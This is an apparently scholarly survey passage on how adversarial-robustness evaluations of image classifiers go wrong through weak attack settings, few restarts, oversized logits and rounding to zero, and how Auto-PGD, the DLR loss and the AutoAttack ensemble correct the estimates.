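On CIFAR-10, the default attack settings also produced a false ranking. Logit squeezing scored 27.0%, the highest of the eight networks Mosbach and colleagues tested and 11 points ahead of adversarial training. Under the strongest attack it scored 1.7%, against 6.7% for adversarial training. Since 1.7% is an upper bound on the squeezed network's robust accuracy, its true lead on these images can't exceed 1.7 points, so most of the 11-point lead was false.

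The same thing happened on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with another ALP model that Kannan and colleagues had released. It had the highest accuracy under the default attack, 31.8%, compared with 25.5% for an adversarially trained network. With more steps and 100 restarts, its accuracy fell to 3.6%, while the adversarially trained network's fell to 16.3%.

SPSA was stronger than the default PGD attack on every defended model, which suggests that the default was too weak. But SPSA still missed most of the problem, leaving the squeezed MNIST model with 54.1% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, squeezing still scored higher than adversarial training under SPSA.

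*Square Attack* (2019) later retested Mosbach's clean-pairing and squeezing models with a random search that changes square patches of the image and uses no gradients. The search needed only one run per image, with up to 20,000 queries to the model, while the strongest PGD attack on MNIST could take two million steps per image (10,000 runs of 200 steps).

| Model | Strongest PGD | Square Attack, one run |
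|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 1.7% | 7.2% |

A very different attack confirmed that these models had little robustness at these limits. It also did better than PGD with 10,000 restarts on one of the four, so PGD had missed some adversarial examples even with that many restarts.

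### Why restarts can matter so much

Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times per image on the MNIST model trained with clean logit pairing, and could break some images only when the attack happened to start from a favourable point.

Let p be the chance that one run of the attack succeeds on a given image. All r runs fail with probability (1 − p)^r, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

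1 − (1 − p)^r

For an image with p = 0.001, this gives:

| Restarts (r) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A single run will almost certainly count this image as robust, and 10,000 runs will almost certainly break it.

The expected success rate for a test set is the average of this formula over all the images. Applying the formula to the average p gives the wrong answer. Suppose that every image has p = 0.3 for model A, while for model B 30% of the images have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0. A single run succeeds on about 30% of images for both models. With ten restarts, the attack succeeds on 97% of images for A and still only 30% for B, so B is much more robust despite having the same single-run rate.

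Real models lie between A and B. On the squeezed MNIST model, one run of the stronger attack broke about 61% of the images that the model had first classified correctly. But 50 of the 1,000 images survived 10,000 restarts, so p must vary widely from image to image. If every image had the same 61% chance of breaking on each run, ten restarts would have left almost none.

Restarts usually make less difference to adversarially trained networks. In the tables above, they lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on MNIST and 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a similar result for another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network's accuracy was 57.2% under a 100-step attack without restarts, and 52.9% when Mosbach tested it on 1,000 images with 1,000 restarts.

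Some researchers now routinely increase the number of steps and restarts to check for gradient masking. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training that reuses old adversarial examples, reports only a slight drop in accuracy when either number increases. The check is useful but can easily miss images for which p, the chance that a single run succeeds, is much smaller than 1/r, where r is the number of restarts. Even after 10,000 failed runs, p could be as high as 0.0003, because an image with that value survives that many runs about 5% of the time.

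### Evidence that some of the robustness was real

Adversarial logit pairing held up better on small datasets than on ImageNet. Under the strongest attacks in the tables above, it scored 88.9% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than adversarial training on both. The MNIST difference is only nine images out of 1,000, which could be chance. When Mosbach and colleagues added pairing to full adversarial training on MNIST, accuracy rose by 1.4 points under the default attack but fell by 2.3 points under the strongest.

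Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, found a clearer benefit on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, about half the limit that Mosbach's group used. They also tested label smoothing, a common training technique that needs no adversarial examples. It gives the true class a target probability below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes, which keeps the logits small, as squeezing does.

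| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | Adversarial logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | 49.4% | 51.0% | 53.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 41.7% | 46.1% | 49.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 34.4% | 45.3% | 48.5% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 7.2% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| SPSA, on 1,000 images | 8.9% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

After 5 steps of PGD, label smoothing seems nearly as good as adversarial training, but most of its apparent robustness is gone after 1,000 steps. The robustness of the adversarially trained and ALP networks barely changes after 20 steps. ALP still leads adversarial training by about three points at 1,000 steps, but by only 0.7 under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen conclude that ALP probably causes some gradient masking that PGD can't detect even with 1,000 steps.

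They also found that much of ALP's effect comes from keeping logits small. Adding logit squeezing to adversarial training gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing did.

The best evidence for squeezing comes from Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. They used a much stronger squeezing penalty than usual, together with random noise, and tested a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8:

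| PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

Under a 20-step attack, this network did slightly better than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 46.90%. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that this network was the less robust of the two under stronger attacks. Still, 41% is far above the 0% typical of standard training, and the curve has nearly levelled off.

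The result doesn't contradict Mosbach's 1.7%, because that was for a different network at twice the perturbation limit. The attack may also have been too weak. Shafahi and colleagues tried at most nine restarts, which lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.86%. If each restart has a 1% chance of breaking an image, nine restarts have less than a 9% chance, so there could be many such images despite the small drop.

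To check for gradient masking, they also raised the perturbation limit until accuracy reached zero, which happened at ε = 255. At that limit an attacker can replace the image with any other, so the result shows only that the gradients were not completely useless.

No one seems to have published a retest of this exact network. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) trained new squeezed networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at ε = 8/255 without using exact gradients. A ResNet-18 kept 23.5% accuracy under SPSA and 20.1% under the Square Attack, and a larger network kept 42.1% and 30.2%. Networks with standard training kept at most 0.3%. Kanai and colleagues conclude that squeezing does more than hide gradients. However, they ran SPSA for only 10 iterations because of the computation it requires, and gave the Square Attack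 5,000 queries per image instead of the 20,000 in the retest of Mosbach's models. It is therefore unclear from their figures how much of the robustness is real.

A retest of label smoothing gives more reason for doubt. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with very strong smoothing, so that the target was 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each of the others. They compared it with an adversarially trained network at ε = 8/255:

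| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps of ε/20 | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD with automatic step size, 100 steps | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD with 20 varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

The attack on the smoothed network became weaker when Fu and colleagues increased the number of steps from 10 to 20. They also halved the step size, which kept the total distance at 2ε, and the attack probably got stuck more easily with smaller steps. A researcher who checks for convergence this way could wrongly conclude that the attack has converged, so it is safer to add steps without shrinking them.

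The last attack chose its starting points to make the logits as varied as possible, and it succeeded on nearly every image with only 20 restarts. Fu and colleagues also tested the smoothed network on adversarial examples made on a network with standard training, and it classified only 8.15% of them correctly. Adversarial examples were therefore easy to find, but the smoothed network's own gradients seldom led to them. This makes the 41% for the squeezed network less convincing, although squeezing and smoothing are different methods.

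Researchers disagree about why smoothing misleads the attack. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) consider the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. An attacker can increase this loss by raising the wrong logit or lowering the true one. If these require opposite changes to a pixel, the one with the larger gradient determines the direction, even when the other would have led to an error. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause of this imbalance, and they avoid it by attacking only one of the two logits for the first part of each run.

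Fu and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. Changing the attack's starting point reduced their smoothed network's accuracy the most, followed by increasing the step size. Changing the loss had the least effect, since an attack that aimed at a different wrong class on each restart still left 25.02% accuracy.

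## A CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients round to zero

The choice of loss had the largest effect on the measured robustness of another CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 that Atzmon and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) retested it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The network classified 81.30% of clean test images correctly. Under the iterative attack with the cross-entropy loss (ε = 0.031, 100 steps, five restarts), its accuracy was still 78.94%. When they changed only the loss, to the margin loss, accuracy fell to about 40%.

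Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17% accuracy, so their evaluation was nearly right. But the standard cross-entropy attack would have misled anyone who used it to compare networks. Under that attack, at the same limit, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, kept about 55% accuracy, 24 points less than Atzmon's network. Under a combination of four stronger attacks, TRADES kept 53.08% and Atzmon's network 40.22%.

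To show the cause, Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran a 100-step cross-entropy attack on 1,000 images at each scale. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, so the network's decisions and its true robust accuracy stay the same. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Division reduced the share of zeros, and the attack then gave a much more accurate result.

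### Where the gradient goes

Write z_y for the true class's logit, zᵢ for the logit of class i, and p for the softmax probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

If z_y rises, the loss changes at the rate p_y − 1. If a wrong class's logit zᵢ rises, the loss changes at the rate pᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

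where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, and the formula becomes

∇L = Σ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

When the network is very confident, every pᵢ in this sum is tiny, and so is the gradient. A sign attack moves a pixel by α whether its gradient entry is 1 or 0.000001, so a tiny gradient wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and once an entry rounds to zero, its pixel stops moving. A larger step size doesn't help, because α times zero is zero. This fits the results on Atzmon's network, where the cross-entropy attack left exactly 78.94% at all three step sizes that Croce and Hein tried, from ε/10 to 2ε.

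Most networks run in single precision (32 bits per number), which can represent positive numbers as small as 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but near 1 its values are roughly 10⁻⁷ apart. In a two-class example with true class y and wrong class w, a pixel might have ∇z_y = −2 and ∇z_w = −1. Brightening this pixel lowers the true logit twice as fast as the wrong one, which narrows the gap between them, so the loss gradient should be positive.

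| Logit gap, z_y − z_w | p_w | True-class term, (p_y − 1) × (−2) | Wrong-class term, p_w × (−1) | Computed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻² | −6.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 120 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 20, p_y is 0.999999998, which rounds to 1, so the true-class term vanishes first. The remaining term has the wrong sign, so the attack darkens the pixel and makes the network more confident in the right answer. Counting zeros in the gradient would miss this failure because the gradient isn't zero. At a gap of 120, both terms are zero and the attack leaves the pixel unchanged. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the gaps to 0.5, 2 and 12, and all three gradients then have the correct sign.

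The thresholds depend on the implementation. The table assumes the program subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, as is usual, and computes the true-class term as p_y − 1. A program that adds up the wrong classes' probabilities instead would get the right sign at a gap of 20. A program that doesn't subtract the largest logit may have to compute e¹²⁰, which is too large for single precision, and would then return an invalid result instead of zero. Some hardware treats numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ as zero, so the wrong-class term disappears at a gap of about 87 instead of 103. Double precision (64 bits) keeps the wrong-class term at a gap of 120 but still loses the true-class term from a gap of about 37.

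### Rescaling also changes the direction of the step

With two classes, rescaling the logits only fixes the rounding, because the exact gradient always points along ∇z_w − ∇z_y. With more classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient.

Suppose the logits of two wrong classes are 2 and 4 below that of the true class. The nearer class has e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the other in the gradient. Dividing the logits by 4 shrinks the gaps to 0.5 and 1, and the ratio falls to e^0.5 ≈ 1.6. Suppose also that brightening a pixel raises the nearer class's logit by 1 relative to the true class and lowers the other's by 3. At the original scale, the weighted sum of these changes is 7.4 − 3 = 4.4, so the attack brightens the pixel. After division, it is 1.6 − 3 = −1.4, so the attack darkens the pixel. With a very large divisor, all wrong classes count almost equally,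 and the attack steps in the direction that raises their average logit, although it only needs one of them to overtake the true class.

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tried several divisors on a small CIFAR-10 network with standard training. They also aimed the attack at the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack.

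| Attack | Original logits | Divided by 10 | Divided by 50 | Divided by 100 | Aimed at the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, ε = 8/255 | 14.04% | 3.51% | 4.40% | 4.51% | 3.08% |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 2.55% | 2.06% | 2.26% | 2.26% | 1.68% |

Dividing the logits by 10 worked better than dividing them by 50 or 100, perhaps because the larger divisors spread the attack over too many classes. Targeting the runner-up class worked best. The targeted loss, −ln p_t for target class t, is large when the network is confident in the true class y. The step then follows ∇z_t − ∇z_y at nearly full size, so the gradient does not round to zero.

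The best logit scale can also be larger than the original. *Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training* is a defence that gives training images different weights, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) attacked it by multiplying the logits by 10. The paper attributes the improvement to removing zeros from the gradient, which seems unlikely because larger logits produce more zeros. The multiplication probably helped because it gives more weight to the nearest wrong class.

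Rescaling had an even larger effect on a network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a loss of their own design and no adversarial training. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacked this ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy PGD | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| Cross-entropy PGD | ε/2 | 90.2% |
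| Cross-entropy PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| Cross-entropy PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| Fast adaptive boundary attack | none | 0.3% |

The step size made no difference until the logits were small enough for the attack to work. The last attack estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the difference between two logits by the size of that difference's gradient. Rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same factor, so the factor cancels out. Pang and colleagues had noticed that the cross-entropy attack did badly on their network and had used their own loss instead, but the attack with their loss still left 31.4%.

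### Two losses that avoid the exponentials

Instead of rescaling the logits, a researcher can use a loss without exponentials. The margin loss from the previous section (the highest wrong logit minus z_y) comes from Carlini and Wagner. It is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Multiplying all logits by a constant c multiplies the loss and its gradient by c, so the signs stay the same. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme constant could still cause rounding problems, and they designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to rule this out:

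DLR loss = ((highest wrong logit) − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. The constant c cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The table shows the three losses for one set of logits at three scales, where the first class is the true class.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
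| 8, 3, 1 | 0.0076 | −5 | −0.71 |
| 80, 30, 10 | 1.9 × 10⁻²², or 0 in single precision | −50 | −0.71 |

The DLR loss has costs of its own. It needs at least three classes, and its denominator changes the direction of the attack. For the logits 8, 3 and 1, the loss changes at a rate of −0.04 with the true logit, 0.14 with the runner-up and −0.10 with the third. The attack therefore spends more effort on lowering the third class than on lowering the true one. This may be why it did worse than the margin loss on Atzmon's network, where it also depended heavily on the step size:

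| Loss | Step size ε/10 | Step size ε/4 | Step size 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% |
| Margin | 40.37% | 40.28% | 42.30% |
| DLR | 57.45% | 51.99% | 44.62% |

On other networks, the DLR loss was the safer choice. Croce and Hein compared the best result for each loss on 43 networks. Attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower. Croce and Hein built an automatic attack that uses both the DLR loss and the cross-entropy loss.

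### Defensive distillation

Researchers had already met this problem in defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T before the softmax. The defender then trains a second network with the same division, using the first network's probabilities for the training images as labels. After training, the defender removes the division.

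This leaves the second network with very large logits. If T is 100 and the network learned to produce a gap of 5 between logits after dividing by T, the gap without the division is 500. In single precision, the cross-entropy gradient then rounds to exactly zero.

The defence seemed to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built new attacks that succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. These attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network and have no fixed perturbation limit, so their 100% success rate isn't comparable with a success rate at a given ε. Adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one. This test doesn't use the distilled network's gradients, so rounding can't affect it.

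### How much rounding error matters

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out which scale keeps rounding error smallest. They consider the relative error, which is the rounding error divided by the size of the number being computed. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, let z₁ and z₂ be the two highest logits, c the factor that multiplies all logits, and p₁ the top class's probability after this scaling. Their upper bound on the relative error in the most important part of the gradient is

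u / (c(1 − p₁)|∇(z₂ − z₁)|)

where u is 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit numbers, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit and 2⁻⁵² for 64-bit. A small c makes the denominator small directly. A large c also makes it small, because 1 − p₁ then shrinks exponentially. The best value lies in between, and with two classes it is the one that makes the scaled gap about 1.28.

Yu and colleagues also report that the exponential itself becomes zero at a gap of 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. Evaluating a network in 16-bit arithmetic to save time therefore makes the problem much more likely.

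An earlier method from the same group always rescaled the logits to a gap of 1. The new one recalculates the best gap at every step. On Atzmon's network, 100-step attacks gave:

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| DLR | 45.10% |
| Cross-entropy, gap of 1 | 40.15% |
| Cross-entropy, recalculated gap | 40.12% |
| Margin | 40.07% |

The cross-entropy loss is as strong as the margin loss on this network when the scale is sensible. The exact scale hardly matters. Compared with a gap of 1, recalculating the gap never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks tested under the maximum norm, and it was slightly less effective on two ImageNet networks.

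On the 14 CIFAR-10 networks other than Atzmon's, the recalculated scale lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points compared with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Yu and colleagues attribute this to rounding too, but rescaling also changes the weight of each wrong class, and their experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Running the ordinary loss in double precision would help separate them, since it reduces the rounding error without changing the weights.

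### Networks with standard training

A network can develop large logits without any defence. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by enlarging the weights, which widens the gaps between the logits. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) warns that growing weights can make the gradient vanish. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, counteracts this growth by penalising large weights. Two networks can therefore differ in logit scale and measured robustness just because their developers trained them differently.

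Lee and Chandrakasan found this problem in many ordinary networks. When they ran a single-step attack at ε = 8/255 on a small CIFAR-10 network without regularisation, the average gap between the top two logits was 7.20 on images where the attack succeeded and 18.73 on images where it failed. At a gap of 18.73, the true-class term usually rounds to zero in single precision. Adversarial examples made on a different network also reduced accuracy slightly more than the attack that used the network's own gradients, to 13.22% instead of 14.04%.

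The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percentage points, when the attack corrected for vanishing gradients by aiming at the runner-up class. It covers four versions of the network at ε = 4/255. Batch normalisation standardises the values passing between layers.

| Network | Single step | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 8.71 | 0.87 |
| With weight decay | 4.48 | 0.19 |
| Four times as wide | 19.48 | 4.51 |
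| With batch normalisation | 18.73 | 6.16 |

Weight decay roughly halved the error for the single-step attack, while extra width and batch normalisation made it much larger. PGD left little accuracy even before the correction, so its errors look small. The network with batch normalisation scored 6.26% before the correction and 0.10% after it, so almost all of its apparent robustness was false.

Such errors can produce false conclusions about network design. Under PGD, with changes limited to a Euclidean length of 1.0, a network 16 times as wide as another seemed 10.14 points more robust. The lead shrank to 0.41 points after Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for vanishing gradients and for abrupt changes of slope inside the network. In another test, they removed most of the weights from a large network trained without weight decay. Its accuracy fell by more than 25 points under the ordinary attack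 but by only about one point under the corrected attack, so removing weights had mostly made the network easier to attack with the ordinary method.

Longer training should also enlarge the logits, but Lee and Chandrakasan trained these small networks for a fixed 100 epochs (passes through the training data), so their figures don't measure this effect. They found that strong regularisation can make an attack less effective in a different way. With increased weight decay, a large network kept 7.11% accuracy under a five-step attack that already included the correction for vanishing gradients, compared with 0.12% for the same network without regularisation. With 100 steps, the advantage disappeared and the heavily regularised network's accuracy fell below 0.1%.

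## More than fifty published models retested with an automatic step size

Most evaluations described so far used a fixed step size. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* traces this practice to Mądry and colleagues, who popularised robust accuracy as a model's accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack. But the best step size varies between networks. Croce and Hein's paper on the DLR loss also introduced Auto-PGD, a version of the attack that adjusts its step size automatically. They used it to retest more than 50 published models.

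### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

After choosing a loss and a perturbation limit, the researcher only has to set the number of iterations. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. The attack halves the step size whenever progress stalls.

Each iteration begins with an ordinary clipped sign step from the current image xₜ to a new image z. Auto-PGD then mixes this step with the previous one:

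xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

The last term, called momentum, dampens back-and-forth movement. If a pixel has just moved up by 4 and the sign step would now move it down by 4, it moves down by only 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. If both moves are upward, it moves up by the full 4.

The attack reviews its step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and the later ones are closer together. In a run of 100 iterations, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

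1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not risen since then.

The second condition detects cycles. If the loss keeps repeating the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, three of every four steps raise it, so the first condition doesn't apply even though the attack is making no progress.

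After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. This fixes the overshooting in the earlier one-pixel example, where the loss −(δ − 3)² peaks at δ = 3 and a step of 5 alternates between 0 and 5. The table shows that example over three halvings, leaving out momentum for simplicity.

| Step size | Starts from | Values of δ | Highest loss so far |
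|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | −4 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 5, 2.5, 5, … | −0.25 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5, 3.75, 2.5, … | −0.25 |
| 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5, 3.125, 2.5, … | −0.016 |

The large early steps also let the attack cross valleys in the loss surface.

### Why the number of iterations says little

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on four adversarially trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran each fixed step size for 1,000 iterations, with the same momentum, on 1,000 test images.

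With a fixed step size, the loss levelled off after a few iterations. Only extremely small steps kept raising it for longer, and they ended with no better results. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every iteration count tested, from 25 to 1,000, and almost always left the models with lower accuracy.

An attack described as "1,000 iterations" may therefore have made nearly all its progress in the first few dozen. Doubling the number of iterations is a weak check for convergence, because on these networks the result would hardly have changed even though a better attack could still raise the loss.

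Auto-PGD makes better use of a long run because its checkpoints scale with the number of iterations. It keeps its first step size for 22 iterations in a run of 100 and for 220 in a run of 1,000. The loss rises more slowly in the longer run but ends higher.

Iterations are also a poor measure of computation, so limiting every attack to the same number of iterations doesn't give them equal computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that some attacks query the model twice per iteration, once forward and once backward, while others add restarts or search for their own settings inside each iteration.

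### Forty-three models and three losses

Croce and Hein next ran Auto-PGD on 43 networks that other researchers had designed to resist attacks under the maximum norm. They compared it with attacks using three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts.

The second column below counts the networks on which Auto-PGD left lower accuracy than all six fixed settings. This is a demanding standard because it compares Auto-PGD with the best fixed setting for each network, chosen after seeing the results. The third column gives the average accuracy for the fixed setting that most often did best, ε/4 with momentum.

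| Loss | Auto-PGD best (of 43) | Average accuracy, ε/4 with momentum | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The automatic step size lowered average accuracy by only one or two points. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to margin lowered it by 4.4 points with a fixed step size, but about two-thirds of that drop came from two networks, Atzmon's and Pang's from the previous section. Such averages are a poor guide to how wrong the result for a particular network may be.

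The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under the cross-entropy attack without momentum, as examples of how much the effect of the step size can vary.

| Network | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Chan | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.77% |

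The step size hardly mattered for Mądry's network. The extreme step of 2ε was the worst choice for Chan's network and the best for the last two. With the DLR loss, the step size made an even larger difference to Wang and Zhang's network, whose accuracy was 54.84% at ε/10 and 35.15% at 2ε.

With the margin and DLR losses, the fixed settings beat Auto-PGD by more than a point only on defences where 2ε was the best step size. Croce and Hein think these defences mask gradients. Such large steps move around the permitted region almost at random, so the attack depends less on following the gradient accurately. If 2ε does better than smaller steps, that is a reason to suspect gradient masking and try other kinds of attack.

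### The AutoAttack ensemble

A better step size can't correct for a misleading loss or a misleading gradient. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into an ensemble called AutoAttack, with settings that stay the same for every model:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations on each of nine target classes.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also with nine target classes.
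- Square Attack, the random search without gradients, with 5,000 queries to the model.

They chose the targeted DLR loss because it was stronger than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In one test, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attack had somewhat of an advantage, with nine runs per image instead of five, but four extra runs are unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

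The retest covered models from 35 papers. On all but one of the 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figure in the original paper. On the exception, accuracy was 0.03 points above the reported figure, which came from an evaluation using 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Thirteen of the 49 networks scored more than 10 points below their reported accuracy, and eight of those scored more than 30 points below. The other 36 differed by less than 10 points, so most of the original evaluations were roughly right.

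The large errors changed the ranking. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, Zhang and Xu's had the highest reported accuracy, 68.7%, and one of Wang and Zhang's was second with 66.9%. After the retest, they ranked 17th and 22nd, both below Mądry's network, whose reported accuracy had been about 20 points lower.

Croce and Hein also tested defences with random components, averaging 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine evaluations.

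### Counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. The table shows why this matters for six CIFAR-10 networks. Croce and Hein tested one of these, by Xiao and colleagues, at ε = 0.031 instead of 8/255.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
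| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Chan | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Every attack in the ensemble did badly on at least one network. FAB didn't break a single image on Xiao's network, where Square Attack did best, but Square Attack was the weakest of the four on Mądry's and Chan's networks. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any retested model.

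An attacker who knows the model can try all four attacks on each image and needs only one to succeed. Averaging the four results would give Wang and Zhang's network an accuracy of 48.8%, which is 22 points too high. Using only the best single attack gives 29.10%, which is still too high because the attacks succeed on different images. Of the 10,000 test images, 217 were classified correctly under FAB but misclassified under at least one of the other three attacks.

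An attack may fool a model with random components once by luck, so Croce and Hein classified each altered image five times. For each image, they kept the attack that fooled the model most often, and they averaged the accuracy over the five runs.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard of robust models. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. This gives the same result as running every attack on every image, but takes less time.

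### Defences that need a tailored attack

A fixed set of attacks works only if new defences resemble those its designers had in mind. RobustBench therefore excludes models that have mostly zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation procedure each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that these features usually make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack works reliably on all such models.

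Xiao's network met these rules, but AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness. In each layer, the network keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image can alter which values it keeps, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. When Croce and colleagues used 30 restarts of Square Attack instead of a single run, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

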